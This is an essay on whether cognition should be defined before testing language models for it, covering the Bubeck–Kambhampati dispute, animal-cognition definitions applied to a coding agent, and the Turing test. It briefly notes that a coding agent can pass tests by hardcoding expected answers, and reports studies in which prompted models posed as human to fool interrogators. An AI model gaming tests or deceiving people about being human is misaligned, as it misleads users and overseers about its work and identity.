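# Defining cognition before testing for it: operational definitions in the argument over whether language models think

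## What the dispute is about and what a definition can do

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems think, whether they understand anything, and whether their internal processing counts as cognition. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what these words mean, and many of them never define the words.

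A case from May 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid, which Erdős described in 1946, gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. That grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. It used algebraic number theory, which hardly anyone had expected to be relevant, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics.

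In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, says that in this proof "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University quoted in the same article, also admired the result. But his working hypothesis is that such models perform "approximate retrieval": they stitch together text that resembles reasoning out of their enormous training material. On this view, the text a model writes before its answer works like the mumbling of a person trying to jog their memory, and the words hardly matter as long as they help the model retrieve something useful.

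Neither man doubts the proof, so checking it again would not help. Kambhampati has experiments to support his position. When his lab replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. This is decent evidence that the reasoning need not take place in the written steps, but weaker evidence that there is no reasoning at all, since some could happen inside the network without being written down. Findings on small open models also may not hold for the largest ones. Bubeck invites people to read the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of it. Both men could use better evidence, but even perfect evidence could not settle anything until they agreed on what "reasoning" is.

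### How developers train a language model, and what one can do

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network on text, often trillions of words of it. At each point the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the ones before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After enough training, a model given "To be or not to" will assign most of the probability to "be". To write, the model adds a likely token to the text, takes the longer text as its new input, and repeats.

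A pretrained model is good at continuing text and bad at answering questions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the second stage, posttraining, which makes the model usable. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human rankings of its outputs. They further train reasoning models to produce a sequence of tokens about the task before responding, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes. Bubeck and Kambhampati interpret this "chain of thought" very differently. Many products then wrap the model in ordinary software, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a "harness". The harness calls the model repeatedly, runs its code, fetches web pages and keeps track of the task.

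A mathematician gave the sceptical view in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, writing that an LLM "at its core is just predicting what text will come next". This correctly describes pretraining, but Millière and Buckner argue that it does not follow that such a system cannot reason. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores posttraining, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, whose objectives are roughly survival and reproduction, but which produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The objection seems logically sound, though rebutting a bad argument against machine cognition does not provide an argument for it.

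By late 2026 the abilities of language models are hard to dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean checked the proof and declared "full confidence" in it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly titled his blog post on the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive label for LLMs from 2021, and Aaronson had to add a note to the post after many readers scolded him for insulting the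 models.

It is less clear how far the ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody had written down the unit distance proof, so the model cannot have looked it up, and the crudest version of the parrot story is wrong. But Kambhampati's version, in which retrieval is "approximate", allows for a new proof. To test it, we would need to know how far a system can go from its stored examples before "retrieval" stops applying.

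### Cognition, thinking, understanding, intelligence, consciousness

Cognition is the broadest of these words. In *Rethinking cognition*, Regolin and Vallortigara (2021) report that it currently covers all activities and processes that deal with acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information. They add that this seems to imply a relatively complex nervous system. An LLM fits the description of information processing but has no nervous system. Some writers use the word more narrowly, only for human-like reasoning. Specialists have not agreed on a definition. In *What is cognition?* (2019), eleven authors from different fields, including Bayne and Brainard, each gave their own view of what the word means.

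Thinking, in most uses of the word, means having thoughts and moving from one to the next, which is one part of cognition. It includes at least two processes. One is association, as when the smell of sunscreen brings a beach to mind, and the beach an unpaid hotel bill. Another is reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion by steps that follow from one another, as when someone works out whether they can afford to pay the bill. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued from considerations of rationality that LLMs do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that the argument fails, and that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so only by association. A person who accepts this reply could agree with Kambhampati about nearly everything and still say that the model thinks.

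Understanding always has an object, such as French, a carburettor or a friend. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) therefore recast the question as "Does S understand T?" and ask people to specify both S and T. S might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model together with the person using it. The Riemann case involved a model, a mathematician and a proof checker. Someone who says that the three together understood the problem does not contradict someone who denies that the model alone did.

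Intelligence usually means how well a system handles a range of problems. It is a matter of degree, and people can rank systems by it without knowing how they work. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or to see red. Someone can consistently believe that a model reasons but feels nothing.

The dispute over method is about cognition, particularly thinking and understanding, the forms of it that people most often say LLMs have or lack. Intelligence comes in mainly through test scores. Consciousness matters only when someone makes it a condition of one of the others. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness.

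### Kinds of definition

People who ask for a definition of cognition may be asking for different things. The most familiar kind of definition is a report of usage. A dictionary entry for "sandwich" records what English speakers call a sandwich, and it is wrong if they do not use the word that way. Regolin and Vallortigara's account of current use is one such report.

A stipulation instead sets how a word will be used in a particular document, so it cannot be false. If a lease states that "pet" means any animal other than a fish, pointing out that people keep goldfish as pets does not refute it. Stipulations cause trouble when people go back to using the word in its ordinary sense. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds an example in the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. In that paper, "reasoning" corresponds to producing intermediate text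 before the solution, but the title says without qualification that the method elicits reasoning in language models. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and so assume what they ought to show. He recommended calling it G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced.

Some definitions give necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, someone is a grandmother if and only if she is a woman who has a child who has a child. Philosophers who want a definition of this form for cognition call it a "mark of the cognitive". A definition can have this form whether its authority comes from how people use the word or from a scientific theory.

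A theoretical definition states what a thing is according to the best available theory of it. For a physiologist, a fever is a rise in temperature that the body produces by regulating itself to a higher level. Future research could show this definition to be wrong. An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether the term applies, such as counting any thermometer reading of 38 °C or more as a fever. Two nurses using it separately will get the same answer. But the procedure and the theory can give different results, since a runner on a hot day may reach 38 °C without having a fever in the physiologist's sense.

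The idea of an operational definition comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the corresponding set of operations. To say what length is, one says how to measure it, for instance by counting how many times a rod fits along a table. A surveyor who finds the distance to a hill by sighting angles performs different operations and so, strictly, uses a different concept, even if both methods give the same number. Bridgman was drawing on Einstein, who had shown that physicists called distant events simultaneous without any procedure for telling whether they were. Psychologists adopted the proposal in the 1930s more enthusiastically than physicists did. Some of the early objections to it also apply to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to replace the question of whether machines can think with a conversational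 test.

Operational definitions appeal to psychologists because psychologists study things that nobody can observe directly. They call such a thing a construct and infer it from measurements. To measure memory, for example, a psychologist reads out twenty words, waits ten minutes and counts how many the listener can repeat. The count is indirect evidence of memory, and a tired person with an excellent memory may score badly. Millière and Buckner apply the same caution to LLMs by distinguishing performance, what a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying capacity. A model may pass because the test items were in its training data, or fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity. How well a test measures its construct is called construct validity.

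Chen and colleagues describe an imaginary disagreement that comes entirely from how understanding is defined. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP consults a table of past observations. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, on the view that performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because only it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. They agree on all the facts, so running the assessment again would not change either one's mind. The dispute between Bubeck and Kambhampati is messier, because they also have no agreed account of what happens inside the model.

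### Three questions of method

Researchers disagree about whether cognition must be defined before testing for it. Bubeck would rather not wait for a definition, and told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab has published critical results, wants systems that apply an algorithm reliably, whatever that ability is called. Millière and Buckner think that people who don't first clarify what they mean by cognition risk talking past one another.

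A sceptic can count every success of a language model as retrieval, however far it is from anything in the training data, and an enthusiast can count every failure as a lapse in a capacity the model really has. No possible observation would then count against either position, so nobody changes their mind when a model produces a new proof or makes a new blunder.

**Can one definition cover humans and machines without equating them?** *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. It says that current models have functional understanding in bounded domains, but not human-like, experiential understanding. This distinction seems reasonable, but anyone who calls both "understanding" needs to explain what they have in common.

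Trust in the systems depends partly on the answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine, "You want the right answer for the right reason". Mathematicians can do without the right reason, because Lean will check a proof whatever produced it. Most medical and legal advice has no such checker, and Chen and colleagues point out that a system's limits in these fields often come to light only after it has failed someone. In science, a researcher who takes an LLM's chain of thought for a record of reasoning may spend years studying the wrong object. Keller and Eisenmann cite warnings that talking about models as minds shapes the laws people write for them and distorts moral judgments about AI. On many views, what people might owe the systems themselves depends on consciousness, which a definition of cognition may leave out.

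## The case for defining cognition first

To judge whether a language model has cognition, a person has to know what cognition is. Experts use the word "cognition" for different things, so two of them can look at the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts without noticing that they are answering different questions.

Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* uses ducks to illustrate why a definition should come first. Convincing a doubter that a duck is a dinosaur requires explaining what a dinosaur is, because more facts about ducks will not help. Biologists count every descendant of the first reptile with legs directly below its body as a dinosaur, and ducks descend from it. The article is about consciousness, but cognition raises the same problem. A list of things Claude can do will not persuade anyone who has a different idea of what cognition is.

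Taken literally, this first step is too strong, and a more sensible version would require a definition only for unfamiliar cases. Children can pick out dogs years before they can define one, and nobody needs a definition of cognition to say that an adult doing long division has it and a brick does not. Resemblance is enough to judge familiar cases like these, but not a language model, which converses like a person but works unlike any living thing.

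People who mean different things by "cognition" can reach opposite verdicts because they interpret the evidence differently. Millière and Buckner argue that researchers bring background assumptions to these debates, often without stating them, and that these assumptions determine which evidence counts and how to interpret it. For example, they describe an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to follow chains of variables in short programs (if *a* = *b* and *b* = 7, what is *a*?). By altering the network's internal states and observing how its output changed, the researchers showed that it had learned a general procedure for tracing the chain that worked whatever the variables and values were.

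The experiment's result matters a great deal for the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from computations that follow the same procedure whatever the contents. The second kind underlies much of the flexibility that people associate with reasoning, and the experiment found it in a transformer. Paul Boghossian, however, holds that a thinker makes an inference only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. On his view the experiment is nearly irrelevant, because it doesn't show whether the network takes any premises to justify a conclusion. The two philosophers could therefore accept all the same measurements and still disagree about how much the experiment matters.

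Published verdicts on LLMs differ in the same way. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) examines standard definitions of reasoning and argues that they do not fit what transformers compute. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from failures on scaled-up logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think. Keller and Eisenmann object that this assumes a system either thinks at the human level or does not think at all. If thinking comes in degrees, the same failures show the limits of a model's ability but do not settle whether it can think.

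### What eleven researchers meant

The eleven short accounts of cognition by Bayne and colleagues in Current Biology differ widely in how much they include. The psychologist Richard Byrne gives the broadest, the information-processing definition that Regolin and Vallortigara report as current usage. Jennifer Mather, who studies octopuses, and Thomas Suddendorf, who studies apes and children, both quote Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook, which defines cognition as all the processes that transform, store, recover and use sensory input. That definition may well include language models, but Mather takes it for granted that the processes occur in a brain, which would exclude them all.

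Other contributors draw the boundary more tightly. The philosopher Tim Bayne ties cognition to the use of concepts, the bee researcher Lars Chittka to processing that goes beyond the current input, and the roboticist Barbara Webb to the use of a model. Nicky Clayton contrasts flexible problem solving, which an animal can transfer to new situations, with simple rules and learned associations, though she thinks that crows and their relatives combine the two. David Brainard, who studies perception, mostly encounters cognition as something he has to keep out of his measurements. The neuroscientist Michael Shadlen thinks his field can do without a precise definition as long as it recognises some basic features. Another neuroscientist, Bence Ölveczky, spent a month asking people who like the word to define it. They told him, among other things, that cognition "requires learning" and "isn't a reflex".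 He suggests that neuroscientists consider giving the word up.

Definitions of cognition differ most plainly over associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect two things that go together, such as an odour and an electric shock. Suddendorf points out that associative learning is cognitive by Neisser's definition. Webb excludes simple learned associations, and Chittka wants to reserve the word for something more complex. The disagreement matters for LLMs because sceptics often say that the models only learn statistical associations. That claim is a reason to deny them cognition if Chittka is right about the word, but it describes one kind of cognition they have if Suddendorf is right.

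### Liberals, conservatives and rooks

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford and another of the eleven, divides researchers into cognition conservatives and cognition liberals. Conservatives think a cognitive process shares something fundamental with the kinds of human thought that people prize. It involves reasoning and mental states such as beliefs and desires, it operates on propositions (mental representations that resemble sentences), and the thinker is typically conscious of it. Liberals count a process as cognitive if it handles information adaptively and scientists can usefully model it as computation.

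Heyes favors the liberal sense of "cognition" but considers both senses legitimate. The conservative sense implies that much of what cognitive scientists study, such as swarms of bees, has nothing to do with cognition. The liberal sense is vague because it relies on words like "information" and "computation", whose meaning philosophers still argue about.

In Heyes's experience, problems arise when people confuse the two senses. Her example is an experiment in which Bird and Emery gave rooks a container of water with a worm floating out of reach. The rooks dropped in stones until the water rose enough for them to reach the worm. According to *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*, they also chose large stones over small ones and water over sawdust. This is undoubtedly cognition in the liberal sense. But she argues that in the conservative sense, the rooks are no more likely to have cognition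 than rats that press levers for food. Both may simply be repeating actions that were rewarded, which psychologists call reinforcement learning. She suspects that a prestigious journal published the rook paper because people mistook reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Experiments on related birds partly support her. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, none of the four crows dropped a stone in their first five trials. They began only after seeing stones fall in by accident, about twelve times on average. But Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, found that the same species preferred sinking objects to floating ones and solid objects to hollow ones. The crows failed when they had to consider the tube's width, and also failed with a U-shaped apparatus.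 The researchers credited them with a "sophisticated, but incomplete" understanding of displacement. A few months later, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, reported the first success by a non-human animal on the U-shaped task, but wrote that very little was known about the cognition behind such performances.

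Heyes's distinction helps researchers choose experiments, though it cannot settle what the crows understand. Researchers don't need another experiment to establish that a rook has cognition in the liberal sense. One more success after training would do little to establish cognition in the conservative sense. It would be much more interesting if a bird got a new version of the task right before it had any chance to learn.

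Heyes therefore advises people to say which sense they mean. Those who mean the conservative one should also say exactly what the animal is supposed to know, and why reasoning explains its behaviour better than some other process. AI researchers could benefit from this advice too. Wei and colleagues gave their paper an unqualified title, but in it they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", as *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* points out.

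### One coding agent under six accounts

Suppose a program that sorts invoices by date crashes whenever an invoice has no date, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens files, changes a line and runs the tests. If they fail, it receives an error message and changes the line again, repeating this until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The system in question is the model plus its harness, since the model alone cannot run anything.

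Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied two open models working as coding agents, in runs with a median length of 52 steps. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity, to tell whether the current program passed its tests. The best probe scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the probe always ranks a passing program above a failing one. Probes trained on one of the models to predict whether the program would pass 25 steps later scored about 0.55 on one set of tasks and 0.65 on another.

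This second result is weaker than it looks. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often be the agent's current program. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not show that the model uses any of this information when it chooses an edit.

The agent has cognition in Byrne's sense because it acquires, stores, retrieves and processes the error message. A payroll system probably has it too. Byrne would give neither verdict much weight, since he thinks that anyone who asks which animals are cognitive is "doomed to disappointment". He would rather know what a system represents. An animal that represents cold only as something unpleasant can learn to avoid cold places, while one that represents it as a point on a scale can also look for ways to get warmer. Similarly, the agent might treat a failed test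 as a cue to try something else or as information about which line is wrong. Its mistakes would help to show which of these it is doing.

Shadlen looks for flexibility, contingency and freedom from immediacy. He finds them in behaviour that is not reflexive or scripted, and in processes that do not have to follow every change in the environment as it happens. The agent seems to have all three. Different errors lead to different edits, its next step depends on the last result, and it can read an error message and then spend ten steps in other files before acting on it. Nobody wrote a script for these edits, though a sceptic might answer that all software is scripted. Shadlen does not say at what point the features add up to cognition, and he says that tasks for studying them need not count as cognitive themselves.

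Bayne holds that a process is cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts, and that concepts have two defining features. The first is that they can be recombined. If Juliette can think that the lion wants to eat her, she must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion. Transformers' results on this are mixed but improving. Millière and Buckner report that, in tests with artificial languages, standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at new structures. Later researchers attributed many of these failures to quirks in the test data, and the networks did much better after the researchers removed those quirks.

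The second mark is that Juliette can think of lions when there are none around. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model to write a particular sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and a representation of aquariums appeared in its internal activity. The representation was weaker, but still above the baseline, when they told the model not to think about aquariums. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images. Telling such a model to imagine one thing while it described a picture of another strengthened its internal representation of the imagined thing for 85–93% of concepts in some layers, compared with 35–59% for an unrelated concept.

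The word "aquariums" was in the instructions, so a reader could object that the stimulus was present. This seems too strict, since Juliette's thought of lions still counts if somebody prompted it by mentioning them. The agent probably has concepts in Bayne's sense, but someone should test both marks on an agent at work, for instance by checking what it represents about a file it has not opened.

Chittka requires "offline processing", which is activity that does more than track the input. One sign of it is that an animal combines information from separate events into something new. The agent often writes several paragraphs between commands, with no new input from outside. That looks like offline processing, although Kambhampati's experiments are a reason not to take the paragraphs at face value. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) points to a clearer case, in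 which models learn to predict the outcome of a test without running the code.

Chittka also warns about hacks. Honeybees can pass a test of a spatial concept without grasping the concept, by flying past the display in a fixed pattern and inspecting it bit by bit. Similarly, a coding agent can pass a test by writing the expected answer into the program. A repair would be convincing if it depended on two separate discoveries, such as an error at step 5 and a file opened at step 30, and also worked on tests the agent had never seen.

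Webb defines cognition as "the ability to use a model" and explains this with a distinction from machine learning. A model-free system stores how well each action has worked in each situation and picks the best. A model-based system has learned what each action leads to, so it can look ahead through several sequences of actions and choose one that reaches its goal. For example, an agent could be model-free if it installs a missing package because that usually makes the error go away, but it is using a model if it leaves a function alone because it has worked out that changing it would break two others.

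Whether LLMs have such models is contested, and van Duijn and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks they lack them in principle. Millière and Buckner describe the best evidence against him, which comes from a small network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers found a map of the board in its internal activity, and when they flipped a square on the map, the network's next move changed to fit. So the network uses the map, but nobody has observed it playing out several moves ahead, which Webb requires. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) supports LeCun's view, at least about what agents do with a model they are given.

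*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares several versions of a coding agent, some of which must write their theory of the environment as a Python program that they can run and correct. An agent that tries out its options on this program before acting is using a model in the plain sense of the word, although the model is in a file and not in the network. Anyone who counts the file as part of the system should say that this agent meets Webb's condition. For an agent without such a file, the missing experiment is to change the network's internal prediction about the program and see whether the agent's next edit changes accordingly. Silva and colleagues leave that to future work.

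If we follow Heyes's advice and use "cognition" in its conservative sense, a claim about the agent's cognition would have to be specific, for example that the agent believes the program crashes because a date can be missing and reasons from this to the repair. The agent may well write a sentence saying this, but the rival explanation is that its training data contained thousands of similar crashes with similar repairs.

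Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state. It must track the truth, be consistent, show up in the same way across different topics, and guide what the model does. Existing detection methods do badly by this standard. Probes that seemed to detect what a model takes to be true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think none of this is necessary, because we attribute beliefs to people based on what they say and do, and could treat LLMs the same way. If Gottlieb and colleagues are right that any thinking LLMs do is probably associative, an LLM could think and still fail the conservative test.

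| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the coding agent | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne | Acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information | Yes | Nothing more |
| Shadlen | Flexibility, contingency, freedom from immediacy | All three present | A rule for when they amount to cognition |
| Bayne | Concepts that recombine and do not depend on a present stimulus | Probably yes | Tests of both marks on an agent at work |
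| Chittka | Offline processing that produces new information | Open | A repair that combines separate discoveries, with hacks ruled out |
| Webb | Using a model to look ahead | Open; yes if the agent consults a model in a file | Changing the internal prediction and watching the next edit |
| Heyes, conservative | Reasoning with beliefs and propositions | Not shown | Stable belief-like states that guide edits, and repairs that familiar patterns cannot explain |

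All six verdicts concern the same agent and the same facts. Where the verdict is open, each account requires a different experiment, which is probably the best reason to define cognition first. A researcher who only wants to know "whether it thinks" has no way to choose among these experiments. But the six contributors had animals in mind, and applying their accounts to software required decisions they never made, such as whether a word in a prompt counts as a stimulus. A definition that works for crows may therefore need further defining before it can be applied to machines.

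### A framework written for machines

Chen and colleagues have tried to do this for the related term "understanding". They divide accounts of understanding into two families. On model-based accounts, a system understands something because of what it has inside, such as a representation that mirrors the thing's structure. On ability-based accounts, to understand is to perform well across a suitable range of tasks. Either kind of account can also require a certain history or subjective experience. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and would be in the same internal state if it had met a different but very similar Alex. People who feel that it understands only the Alex it met think that history matters. Some people consider subjective experience necessary for understanding love or grief.

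To show what happens when nobody states an account, they imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded its internal representations, another has its benchmark scores, a third knows how developers trained it, and a fourth has a view about what it experiences. Each has evidence for a different claim, so they talk past one another. Chen and her co-authors propose a procedure in five steps:

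1. Specify the system.
2. Specify what it is supposed to understand.
3. Choose an account of understanding, with any extra requirements.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account and is broad enough for the claim, and narrow the claim if it is not.
5. State the verdict.

The fourth step matters most. For example, the probes of Silva and colleagues bear on a model-based version of the claim that coding agents understand software, but they covered two models in one harness and did not show that the models use what they represent. This evidence supports only the more modest and more defensible claim that these two models carry some information about whether the program in front of them works.

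The procedure also helps with the two imaginary scientists' disagreement over whether a table of observations or an equation better understood falling objects. If Dr Benchmark tests both on a time that is not in the table, only the equation gives an answer. Someone who thinks understanding is performance, and who cares about new cases, can then agree with Dr Decode that the equation understands better without giving up that view.

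But the framework does not establish which account to use, and its makers did not intend it to. They suggest that the choice depends on the purpose. Performance may matter most in a tool, internal structure in a system that scientists study to learn about intelligence, and history or experience in a companion. This seems right for engineers, who have a purpose, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a single answer to whether the machine understands, regardless of purpose.

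### Is it only a dispute about words?

If the verdict on the coding agent changes with the definition, perhaps the argument is only about a word. The standard example is William James's squirrel. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. James thought this distinction left nothing to dispute.

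In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to test whether a dispute is merely verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still state something they disagree about. If two people are arguing about what freedom is, they can call what each of them means freedom₁ and freedom₂. If they then agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ involve, the dispute was verbal. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others. Two biologists may agree on every fact about an ant colony and still argue over whether it has cognition, while two others who use the same words may disagree about what the ants do.

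Bubeck and Kambhampati would still disagree if they gave up the words "reason", "think" and "retrieve". They have reason to expect different answers to whether the largest models would perform just as well with irrelevant intermediate text, as the models in Kambhampati's experiments did, and to how quickly success falls off as problems become less like anything in the training data. Whether a coding agent's internal predictions guide its edits is a similar question. The dispute is therefore partly verbal, but it also includes disagreements about mechanism that researchers can test.

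Other disagreements are about how the word affects its audience. Chalmers notes that a dispute over what counts as torture can be verbal and still have grave consequences, because the word affects how people treat the act. "Cognition" is a milder case. Chittka complains that biologists who apply the word to plants have evidence only of information processing, but give readers the impression that plants do some kind of thinking. A company that describes its product as "reasoning" may profit from a similar impression. Byrne and Chittka could agree on every fact about plants and still disagree about whether it is wise to use the word for them.

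Chalmers also allows for an exception. Some words may express concepts so basic that people who give them up have no other way to say what they disagree about. "Good" and "conscious" might be such words. If someone holds that only conscious things think, banning "think" may just move the argument to "conscious", where neither side can restate it in other words.

Even after the parties settle all of this, one of them might still want to know which of the subscripted senses is *really* cognition. Chalmers thinks nothing important depends on the answer, unless they are interested in the word itself. If Chalmers is right, the argument for defining cognition first shows that people should say which sense they are using, but not that they must all use the same one. They could even drop the word and argue directly about models, concepts and beliefs. That would not trouble Heyes, who thinks the general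 concept of cognition is of little use to science.

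## Replacing the question with a test

Some people, tired of arguing over what "thinking" or "cognition" means, propose to drop the word and measure something else instead. In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" and then declined to discuss it in those words.

### Turing's substitution

The obvious first step would have been to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use. Turing considered this dangerous because it seemed to imply that an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. His argument is a little hasty, since a poll might establish that English speakers use "fever" for a high body temperature, but a nurse would still need a thermometer to tell whether a patient had one. Turing did have a good reason to distrust usage, though, because in 1950 people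 had hardly ever applied "think" to anything except humans and animals, so it was unclear from their usage whether the word could apply to a computer.

Turing therefore replaced the question with one he considered closely related and much less ambiguous. It is based on a game in which an interrogator sits alone and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, for instance by describing his hair as long, while the woman tries to help. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and people now usually play the game with a machine and a human who both try to pass as human.

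The version with the man and the woman sets the score a machine has to match, as the philosopher Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to Turing's paper. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine that also fools him in 30% meets Turing's standard, even though the interrogator usually gets it right. Later researchers often require 50%, the score an interrogator would get by guessing.

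Turing saw several advantages in the game. Typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the machine isn't penalized for lacking skin. The interrogator can also bring up almost any subject. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The other player declines to write the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and takes thirty seconds to give a sum that is wrong by 100, perhaps on purpose.

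Turing worried that a machine might lose the game because what it does, though it deserves the name of thinking, is very different from what a person does. A man who pretended to be a computer would similarly give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play well. So success in the game counts in favour of thinking, but failure does not count against it.

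Copeland concludes that Turing never meant to define thinking, although Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described the game as an operational definition in 1956 and many others have done so since. In his view, the game is only a criterion of thinking, as breathing unaided is a criterion of being alive. Anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but so is a patient on a ventilator. Copeland also cites a 1952 discussion in which Turing said he did not want to give a definition of thinking. This reading seems right, and it protects Turing from some objections to operational definitions, but the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which passes by looking up its replies in a table, is still a problem for the test.

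Turing said he considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also admitted that he could not abandon it altogether, since people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate. This is a large concession, because whether the game is a good substitute depends on what thinking is, and repeating the game would not settle that.

Turing made two predictions for the end of the century. The first was that computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this figure was part of his forecast, not the criterion for passing. The second was that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A quarter of a century after that date, anyone who says publicly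 that Claude thinks can still expect many people to disagree.

### What happened when language models played

Three language models have now passed a controlled version of the game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who completed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Some models were given background information and told to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

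With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the human in 73% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without it, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. The researchers included it to check that interrogators could spot a machine at all. They then ran another 396 fifteen-minute games, in case five minutes had been too short. GPT-5 with the persona won 59%, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

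When any of the three models used the persona, interrogators could not pick out the human more often than by guessing, which is the usual standard for passing. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama fulfilled Turing's forecast overall, since interrogators identified them correctly in less than 70% of games. The older GPT-4o, which played only without a persona, did not fulfil it, winning 21% of its games.

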